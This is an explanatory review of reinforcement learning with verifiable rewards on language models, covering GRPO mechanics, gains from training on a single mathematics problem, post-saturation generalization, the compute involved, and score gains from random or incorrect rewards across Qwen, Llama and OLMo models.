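# Large capability gains from very small amounts of reinforcement learning on language models

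## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and what a small budget means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by checking each of its answers with a program and making answers that pass more likely. It suits tasks where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics problems with a known final answer or code that has to pass tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*. They used the same training setup as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer, with a checking function. They acknowledge that others had already trained models on answer matching in mathematics.

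Since 2025 researchers have found that very little RLVR can raise benchmark scores substantially. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised a small open model's score on a standard mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on one problem. Other groups have obtained large gains by using random rewards or by training only a handful of parameters. Most of this evidence comes from open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters tested on mathematics, and results from one family of models often fail to replicate in another. Judging these results requires knowing exactly what was small in each case, and that requires understanding how a run works.

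### From base model to reinforcement learning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. Lambert and colleagues applied SFT to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, then trained them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally applied RLVR. Many of the small-budget experiments skip the middle stages and apply RLVR directly to a base model.

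*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm that most of these experiments use, puts SFT and reinforcement learning into one formula. SFT uses answers from outside the model and gives every token in them the same weight, while reinforcement learning uses answers from the model being trained and gives each a weight that may be large, small or negative. RLVR therefore has nothing to reward unless the model at least occasionally produces a passing answer by itself.

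### One training step

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). At each training step, the trainer samples a group of responses from the current model for each problem in a batch, with enough randomness that the responses differ. The checker gives each response a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The trainer converts the rewards into advantages, then adjusts the weights to make tokens in responses with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in responses with a negative advantage less probable. The next step uses new responses sampled from the updated model.

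The advantage of a response is its reward, less the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO estimates this from the group's rewards instead, which saves the memory that network would need. But it often needs many more samples per problem, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, because it compares each response only with the others in its group.

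If two of the eight responses in a group are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

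If all eight responses are correct, every reward equals the average, so the numerator is zero for each response. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is then exactly zero for every response. The same happens when all eight are wrong. In both cases, the group produces no policy-gradient signal.

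Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turned this observation into an identity. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the update from that group, leaving clipping and the penalty terms aside, is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in weight space that would make the correct responses more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the wrong ones. The factor $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.5 for four correct out of eight, 0.433 for two, and zero for none or eight. A problem therefore teaches most when the model gets it right about half the time.

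Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight responses, that is under 1% when $p$ is one half, but 66% when $p$ is 0.05. Bay and Yearick put the average at 44% over the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a dataset with recorded solve rates. Nearly half the sampling would then contribute nothing to the policy gradient. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

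### What GRPO maximises

Written out with the terms that appear in these studies, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{mean}_i\,\operatorname{mean}_t\,\ell_{i,t}\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} + c\,H, \qquad \ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \tilde{\rho}_{i,t}A_i\big)$$

Each token $t$ of response $i$ contributes a term $\ell_{i,t}$. The objective averages these terms over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and samples. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives the token divided by the probability it gave when it sampled the response, and $\tilde{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts because the trainer usually makes several gradient updates from one round of responses.

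Clipping limits how much the training objective can gain from that drift. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, raising the probability of a token in a well-rewarded response stops improving the objective once the probability passes 1.2 times its starting value. For a token in a poorly rewarded response, lowering the probability stops helping below 0.8 times. Updates to other tokens can still push a probability past these limits. The upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more. *DAPO* gives the example of a token at probability 0.01, which can benefit from a rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping also does nothing on the first update of a step, when all probabilities are still at their starting values. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling, so clipping never took effect there,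 whereas Wang and colleagues made eight.

The second term penalises distance from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The usual estimate for one token is $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0.001. *DAPO* drops the term, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

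The last term, $H$, is the policy entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the responses. A positive $c$ encourages the model to keep its outputs varied. The original GRPO does not include this term, but the software that Wang and colleagues used adds it by default, and they left $c$ at 0.001. The KL and entropy terms do not depend on the rewards, so they still act on a unanimous group. This matters because the same team found that training on the entropy term alone, with no reward, also raised their model's test score by more than 25 points.

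"GRPO" in a paper's title leaves many details of the training method unspecified. Two GRPO runs may differ in clipping range, updates per step, and whether they include a KL or entropy term.

### How the scores are measured

MATH is a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH500 is 500 problems that OpenAI selected from the MATH test set. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder and has only 30 problems each year. One problem is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH500 and 3.3 on a year's AIME.

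The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single answer is correct. Wang and colleagues estimated it on AIME by averaging eight runs of the test, and *DAPO* averages 32. On MATH500, Wang's team took one answer per problem, with no random sampling. Averaging reduces the noise from random sampling, but not the uncertainty from having few problems. Treating the problems as a random sample gives a standard error of about 2 points for a score of 50% on MATH500, and about 7 points for a score of 20% on a single run of AIME. A gain of 30 points on MATH500 is far larger than this noise, but a gain of 5 points on AIME may not be.

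Published scores also tend to come from the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at a given training step). Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and by default reported the one with the highest average score across their six test sets. Because that checkpoint is chosen from up to a hundred, its reported score will be somewhat higher than what it would score on new problems of the same kind.

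Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 5%, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 40% and pass@64 is 96%. Comparing pass@1 with pass@64 helps distinguish two kinds of improvement. If pass@1 rises while pass@64 stays the same, training has probably increased the frequency of correct answers that the model could already find. If pass@64 rises as well, the model is solving problems that it hardly ever solved before. Pass@8 is also the probability that a training group of eight answers contains at least one correct answer to reward.

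### The senses in which a budget can be small

The number of distinct problems is the budget that has drawn the most attention, but it is a poor guide to the amount of training. To run GRPO on one problem, Wang and colleagues copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight responses to each copy. Each step had 1,024 responses and eight gradient updates, so the full 2,000 steps had about two million responses and 16,000 updates. Their comparison run on 1,209 problems used the same batch size, so cutting the data to one problem did not reduce the computation per step. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from one mathematics sample, which is likewise a saving in data.

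Training steps come closer to measuring the amount of training, but their size varies. Each step in *DAPO* uses 16 responses to each of 512 problems, eight times as many responses as in the one-problem run. Those responses can be up to 20,480 tokens long, whereas Wang's team capped them at 3,072. When a trainer discards unanimous groups, the reported "steps" are learning steps, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of that, for example five times as many. Two runs of a hundred steps can easily differ more than tenfold in the number of responses they use.

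Sampled responses and compute are the best measures of a training budget, but they depend heavily on model size. The final RLVR run of Lambert and colleagues took 65 hours on 8 GPUs (about 520 GPU-hours) for their 8-billion-parameter model and 46 hours on 256 GPUs (about 11,800 GPU-hours) for their 405-billion-parameter model.

The reward can also contain little information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so the verdicts in a step with 1,024 responses carry at most 128 bytes, however long the responses are. Random rewards carry no information about correctness, yet the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that they raised one 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. A run with random rewards still contains some information. *Probe with Participation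 Trophies* (2026) found that the response to coin-toss rewards depends sharply on what the prompt contains.

Finally, a run may train or change only a few weights. A researcher may freeze the model and train only a small addition to it, or may train every weight and find afterwards that most of the stored values are the same as before. Either kind of run can still use any number of sampled responses and steps.

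A run can therefore be tiny by one measure and ordinary by all the others, as the one-problem experiment was. Training steps and compute matter most for deciding when to test a model, because developers space their evaluations in those units. The measurement interval is the gap between two capability evaluations, in steps or in compute. Lambert and colleagues evaluated their 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and their 70-billion-parameter model every 40. In one run by Wang and colleagues, on a single number-theory problem, the first saved checkpoint, at step 20, already scored 28 points above the base model on MATH500. No later checkpoint of that run did better, so the whole rise happened within one measurement interval. This raises the question of how far apart two evaluations can be before a large change in capability can occur between them.

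## Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues tested how far they could shrink an RLVR training set before the results suffered. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and 1,209 problems taken at random from a public collection of about 40,000. For this model, they could cut the training set to one problem with almost no loss in performance.

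### Choosing the problem

The team first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, or about fifty passes through the pool. They recorded the model's accuracy on each problem in each pass, then ranked the problems by the variance of that accuracy, from highest to lowest. A problem that the model always or never solved had zero variance. The problem numbers below are these ranks, so problem 1 had the highest variance.

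In Problem 1, the pressure on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and an 8 mph wind puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The model has to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The constant of proportionality is 1/256, so the answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.699 mph. The dataset's label is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

The base model could already nearly solve this problem, usually getting every step right except the final cube root. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% gave 12.7 and 6.3% gave 12.8, the answer that earned the reward. At a 6.3% success rate, about 41% of groups of eight answers contain at least one rewarded answer, so roughly 52 of the 128 copies of the problem would have produced a training signal in the first step.

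The ranking run itself took a lot of compute. With the same batch size, its 500 steps produced 512,000 responses, covering the whole pool. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* that methods of this kind do not really save data if they need the full dataset to find the right example. The objection is less serious for this model because the choice of problem mattered much less than the ranking procedure suggests.

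### Results by problem

The headline score of 73.6% on MATH500 came from training on problem 13, a geometry question about a line cutting a circle. Training on the wind problem gave 72.8%, and training on the full pool gave 73.6%. The base model averaged 17.6% across six mathematics tests. Training raised that average to 35.7% with problem 13, 35.0% with the wind problem and 35.9% with the full pool. Training on both problems together gave an average of 36.6%, about the same as the 36.7% from the 7,500 training problems of MATH.

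The starting score of 36.0% slightly exaggerates the gain. Wang and colleagues evaluated the original model in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but their software saved checkpoints in 32-bit format. When they saved the untrained model the same way, it scored 39.6%. Measured from that score, the gain from training on problem 13 is 34.0 points instead of 37.6.

The team also trained a separate model on each of twelve other problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The scores below are each run's best on MATH500 alone, so some are a little higher than those above.

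| Problem | Subject | Best MATH500 score (%) | Step of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra (wind pressure) | 74.0 | 1,860 |
| 2 | Number theory | 70.6 | 220 |
| 4 | Number theory | 65.6 | 80 |
| 7 | Intermediate algebra | 64.0 | 580 |
| 11 | Number theory | 64.0 | 20 |
| 13 | Geometry | 74.4 | 1,940 |
| 16 | Algebra | 67.0 | 600 |
| 17 | Counting and probability | 67.2 | 220 |
| 605 | Precalculus | 71.8 | 1,040 |
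| 606 | Number theory | 64.4 | 460 |
| 1,201 | Geometry | 71.4 | 940 |
| 1,207 | Geometry (wrong label) | 54.0 | 100 |
| 1,208 | Counting and probability (very hard) | 45.0 | 240 |
| 1,209 | Precalculus | 72.2 | 1,140 |
| All 1,209 | Mixed | 75.2 | 1,160 |

Twelve of the fourteen problems raised the score by at least 28 points. Problem 1,209, the lowest in the ranking, raised it more than most of the problems near the top. A problem's subject was also a poor predictor of which subjects the model improved in. The model scored 66.1% on the number theory part of MATH500 after training on problem 11, a number theory question, and 82.3% after training on problem 605, a precalculus question.

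The two exceptions are problems for which the model almost never earned a reward. Problem 1,207 is labelled 4/5, but the correct answer is 2/3, and problem 1,208 is too hard for the model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a study of GRPO in a small artificial world, found that the outcome there depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new behaviour. Near the critical number, chance decided the result, so a single run could mislead in either direction. The wind problem starts with dozens of such groups per step, and problem 1,208 with close to none. Training on problems 1,207 and 1,208 still raised the score, by 18 and 9 points respectively, so part of the improvement does not need correct answers.

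Wang and colleagues also tried a shortened version of the wind problem that asked only for the cube root of 2,048, the one step that was difficult for the model. Training on this version brought the model's MATH500 score to only 65.4%. They suggest that the full problem is more useful because the model has to set up an equation and work through several steps, which leaves more room for different solutions.

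### Other models

Training on the wind problem had very different effects on other models. The table gives scores before and after this training and, for comparison, the average over the six tests for the full pool.

| Model | MATH500 before | MATH500, one problem | Average before | Average, one problem | Average, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 72.8 | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
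| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2 | 43.6 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.4 | 74.6 | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 45.8 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.0 | 78.0 | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, in the fourth row, is Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-parameter base model. Before any further training it scored 73.4% on MATH500 and 35.6% on average, almost exactly what the base model reached after training on problem 13. Training on one problem therefore raised the base model's scores on these tests about as much as Alibaba's post-training had. Training the instruction-tuned version on the wind problem added only 1.2 points on MATH500, and training it on the full pool did little better.

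Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from Meta, gained 5 points on MATH500 and 1.5 on average. Training on the full pool did not help much either, so the number of problems was probably not the limit. Training was also unstable, and almost every Llama run began to decline before step 200.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from examples of long step-by-step reasoning, gained 7 points from training on one problem but began to get worse after about 100 steps. It did better with more problems, averaging 44.3% with one, 47.9% with sixteen and 49.1% with the full pool. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B also improved with more problems, averaging 15.0% with one, 21.0% with sixteen and 22.0% with the full pool. The finding that one problem is as good as a thousand is therefore strongest for base models that already had a great deal of mathematics in their pretraining.

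The choice of algorithm mattered less. With PPO in place of GRPO, the wind problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 72.4% on MATH500.

### When the gain arrived

The steps of the best scores range from 20 to 1,940, which might suggest that some problems teach a hundred times faster than others. This is misleading, because a run can make most of its gain early and then creep upward for a long time. For the wind problem, Wang and colleagues give scores at six points in the run:

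| Step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 score (%) | 36.0 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 74.0 |

By step 60 the model had gained 33.8 of its eventual 38 points. The other 1,800 steps added 4.2 points, about twice the standard error of a single MATH500 score. Training on problem 11 raised the score faster at first, to 64.0% at step 20 compared with 53.8% for the wind problem, but never raised it further.

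The best steps are all multiples of 20 because checkpoints were saved every 20 steps, so the scores don't show what happened between checkpoints. Problem 11's gain of 28 points could have built up evenly over the first 20 steps or come almost entirely in a few of them. Its true peak could also have been at any step before 40, with a score higher than 64.0%.

A large share of the gain can also come late, as it did in training on problem 13. The model's average over the six tests rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half of the total gain of 18.1 points. Step 500 may have been a temporary low, so this comparison may overstate the late improvement. But the run can't have finished improving by then, unlike the run on problem 11.

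### Learning after the training problem is solved

When the model trained on only the wind problem or only problem 13, its accuracy on that problem came close to 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. With the wind problem, the average score over the six tests rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. They did not see it when they trained on the full pool, where training accuracy had still not reached its limit after 2,000 steps and test scores did not improve noticeably after step 1,000.

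This seems to conflict with the way GRPO works, since a group in which every answer is correct has zero advantage. The explanation is that the model still fails occasionally. If it solves the problem 99% of the time, the probability that a group of eight contains at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077$$

About 10 of the 128 groups in each step contain a failure. In a group with exactly one failure, the failed response has an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the seven correct responses has an advantage of about +0.38. The update therefore pushes strongly against a rare failure. The average standard deviation over the batch is only about 6% of what it would be for a problem that the model solves half the time, so the total signal is weak, but it continues for hundreds of steps. Even at 99.9% accuracy, about one group per step contains a failure. The team measured the policy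 gradient during the wind-problem run, and it stayed above zero after step 100.

The failures continue partly because the entropy term rewards varied output. Without this term, the wind-problem run improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly during training (a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6) added another 0.8. The authors suspect that the entropy term pushes the model to try new ways of answering, while training on the one problem suppresses those that no longer lead to the right answer. They leave a rigorous test to future work.

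After about 1,400 steps of training on the wind problem, the model's responses to it became long stretches of meaningless multilingual text with the correct calculation mixed in. By then the model had produced more than 1.4 million responses to that problem. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it reached its best MATH500 score, 74.0%, at step 1,860, while its training responses were still garbled. Words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" also became more common in its test answers late in the run.

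Other studies have found less improvement after saturation. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight problems and defined saturation as the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. The model gained 29.7 points on MATH500 before saturation, which came at step 302, and at most another 1.5 afterwards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. The model stopped improving on validation problems early in training, and later updates went mostly to problems it had almost mastered. Wang's runs did keep improving after saturation, but such improvement is usually small compared with the gain the model has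 already made.

### Which parts of the training signal matter

To find the source of the gain, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the objective one at a time, always training on the wind problem.

| Parts of the objective in use | Label | Best MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 39.8 |
| Policy gradient only | 12.8 | 71.8 |
| Policy gradient and weight decay | 12.8 | 71.4 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL | 12.8 | 70.8 |
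| All, including entropy | 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Weight decay and KL, no policy gradient | 12.8 | 39.0 |
| Entropy only | 12.8 | 63.4 |
| All | 12.7 (correct) | 73.4 |
| All | 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes guesses it) | 57.0 |
| All | A large number that the model never guesses | 64.4 |

The policy gradient, the part that depends on the rewards, accounts for nearly all of the gain by itself. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, makes no clear difference. The authors therefore conclude that the one-problem gain is different from "grokking", which depends heavily on weight decay. The late improvement resembles grokking, in that a small network that groks memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise.

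The gain from the entropy term alone came within the first 20 steps. With further training, the outputs became random and the score fell to zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 6.2 points in 4 steps of the same training, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 7.0 points in 10. The authors suspect that this gain comes from answers in a more usable format.

The label experiments are consistent with this explanation. Correcting the label from 12.8 to 12.7 changed little, even though the base model gave 12.7 about nine times as often as 12.8. When the model never produces the label, the policy gradient vanishes, and the score of 64.4% is close to the score from training on entropy alone. The label 4 did more harm because the model could learn to give that answer, so training reinforced bad reasoning.

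Such errors do less harm in a large dataset. When the team gave random wrong labels to 60% of the full pool, the model still reached 71.8%. With 90% wrong labels, it reached 67.8%, which is lower than its score after training on the wind problem alone, even though about 120 problems still had correct labels.

The wind problem also raised scores without training. When the team put it in the prompt with a solution that the model had written, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached through training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose only to 59.0%, so training added much more in its case.

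### Responses and compute

The run on problem 11 used 1,024 responses per step and reached its best score after 20,480 responses. The authors say that training on one problem may need more computation than training on many.

The compute is roughly 8 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, with 2 used to generate the token and 6 to train on it. Each response is used for training only once, because each step divides its responses into eight updates of 128. The table assumes that every response reaches the 3,072-token limit, so the true figures are probably lower. However, calculating the KL term and the old token probabilities can add up to 50% more compute.

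For comparison, Rahman and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-Math on a further trillion mathematics tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19 trillion tokens takes about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

| Step | Responses | Tokens, at most | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
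| 20 | 20,480 | 63 million | $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 1/230,000 |
| 60 | 61,440 | 189 million | $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 1/75,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,048,000 | 6.3 billion | $7.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 1/2,300 |

Most of the gain from training on the wind problem therefore took less than a seventy-thousandth of the compute that went into the model beforehand. The full run used more than thirty times as much compute as its first 60 steps and added about 4 more points.

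Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of responses directly. In each batch of $K$ problems, their method samples one response per problem, picks the problem with the most uncertain outcome, and samples a full group of $G$ responses only for that one. Each step takes $G + K - 1$ responses instead of $K \times G$, or 135 instead of 1,024 with 128 problems and groups of eight. They report that accuracy remains competitive.

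### Later studies with one or a few problems

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the data reduction on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 8, 16, 128, 256 and 1,209 problems. The runs with at least 16 problems all ended at about the same accuracy, and the run with 8 ended lower. They support the result with a theorem in which the number of updates needed grows only with the logarithm of the improvement required. But the theorem doesn't cover how many distinct problems are needed, and it assumes that each update is on average right for the whole range of problems. Repeating a single problem breaks that assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain why one problem can be enough.

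Rahman and colleagues found that eight problems were enough for the same model. At the step where the eight-problem run stopped improving, a run on 2,048 problems was no better on the mathematics tests. They first discarded any problem that the model solved in none or all of 16 attempts, then, unlike Wang's team, picked at random across levels of difficulty. This filter may explain why their eight problems worked and Zhang's did not, since even a few problems that never earn a reward make up a large part of a set of eight.

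Their comparison with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct confirms that the result depends on the model. Llama reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps, gained 10.8 points on MATH500 and then stopped improving. It needed at least 512 problems to generalise well. The authors found that Llama often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it, which suggests that it was memorising answers, and they take its fast saturation as a sign of this. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also saturated within 100 steps in the one-problem runs and generalised very well, so fast saturation alone can't explain Llama's weaker generalisation.

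Researchers got the Llama base model to generalise from so little data by first fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning, which proved necessary. Further pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect. This supports the view that the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from what the models had learned before reinforcement learning.

The gains also extend beyond mathematics. In Wang's experiments, training on problem 13 raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the full pool lowered it to 42.2%. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight science problems, and it gained 14.5 points on hard science questions and 25.3 on MATH500. Training on eight graph puzzles raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.0 points, more than on either of the two graph tests. Both models improved more at mathematics than at the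 tasks they were trained on, so they were probably recovering an ability they already had.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* tested this transfer most widely. It trained the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B on one problem at a time for 140 steps, with 2,048 responses per step, or about 287,000 in all. Training on one prealgebra problem raised the average score across eight subject areas from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 19.5% after training on the MATH dataset and 25.0% with a selected subset of it. The choice of problem mattered here, since one geometry problem raised biology from 5.1% to 55.1% but lowered mathematics from 20.4% to 15.5%.

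These gains are large in large part because the starting score was so low. Random guessing would average 10% on multiple-choice questions with ten options, so a score of 5.1% means the base model was often failing to give a usable answer. Adding one worked prealgebra example to the prompt, without any training, raised the biology score to 40.3%, and the model can't have learned that much biology from a prealgebra problem.

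The same team also had other language models write a problem that combines several sciences, and reports that it worked better than any single natural problem. The task is to find how many photons of a given wavelength it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The label is 2, which several strong models agreed on. But with the constants given in the problem, two photons supply only 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole required, so the strict answer is 3. As with the wind problem, the problem was useful for training even though its label was not exactly correct.

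Reinforcement learning may not be necessary either. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) used supervised training on critiques of many different answers to one problem. It reports gains in mathematics and logic that match or exceed those from reinforcement learning, with much less compute. Training on a single problem can apparently produce a large improvement under quite different methods, provided that the model sees many different attempts at solving it.

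## Training on random and wrong rewards

Wang and colleagues' model improved even when its one training problem had a wrong label. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested wrong rewards on a much larger scale. They used the same algorithm throughout and changed only the reward rule, which in one case was a coin toss. Their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the 21.4-point gain from random rewards mentioned earlier.

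### Five reward rules

Each run trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems. Each step used 16 responses to each of 64 problems and made eight gradient updates, with no KL or entropy term. A full run used about 307,000 responses and took about 24 hours on eight GPUs. The number of problems, the number of steps and the amount of compute were all ordinary, and only the information in the reward was small. The team reported the final score, smoothed over ten steps, to avoid the bias of picking the best checkpoint.

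The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting score of 49.4%. The last column is explained further below.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 | Answers containing Python at step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer matches the correct label | 28.8 | 29.1 | 47 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.0 | 27.1 | 72 |
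| Incorrect | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 | 86 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 15.6 | 21.4 | 82 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 22.0 | 13.8 | 93 |

All five rewards improved the model substantially within the first 50 steps, though random rewards took longer to reach their full effect. The format reward was well ahead of the random one at step 150 but well behind it at step 300. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with all five, but with random rewards it started to improve only after 100 steps.

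These results are surprising because theory predicts otherwise. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that a checker rewards a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. On average, a correct answer then earns

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

more than a wrong one. According to the analysis that *Checking the Checkers* summarises, a model learns if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and collapses if it is negative. A fair coin gives $J = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The incorrect reward never pays for a correct answer and sometimes pays for a wrong one, so its $J$ is negative, yet it raised the score by 24.1 points.

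Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why incorrect labels help. Many are close to the right answer, so they reward mostly sound reasoning. They also work partly as a format reward, because a response can match a label only if the checker can find an answer in it. Some labels assumed to be wrong may also be right. When Zhu and Kang (2026) built labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% of them proved correct.

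Neither reason applies to random rewards. The coin does not even have to be fair, since reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 eventually raised the score by a similar amount, 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, the probability that a group of 16 responses contains any reward is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016$$

so only about one of the 64 groups in each step produces a signal. In that group, one arbitrary response usually gets an advantage of about +3.87 and the other fifteen get about −0.26. The rewarded response is no more likely to be correct than the others. The authors suspect that GRPO's clipping rule produces the gain, which other researchers dispute.

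Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the reported figures with official and standardised evaluations, and question the scores given for models before reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which needs no training.

### Newer problems and other models

The gains were much smaller on problems written after the models' release. On AIME 2024, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards by 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, a gain of less than one and a half problems at most. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are further from what the model learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards have less to bring out. Contamination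 of the older test may also explain the difference.

The team then tried the same five rewards on eight more models. The general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its fine-tuned version improved significantly only with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with correct and majority-vote rewards, but spurious rewards had little effect or lowered its score. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, perhaps because they retain less from pretraining.

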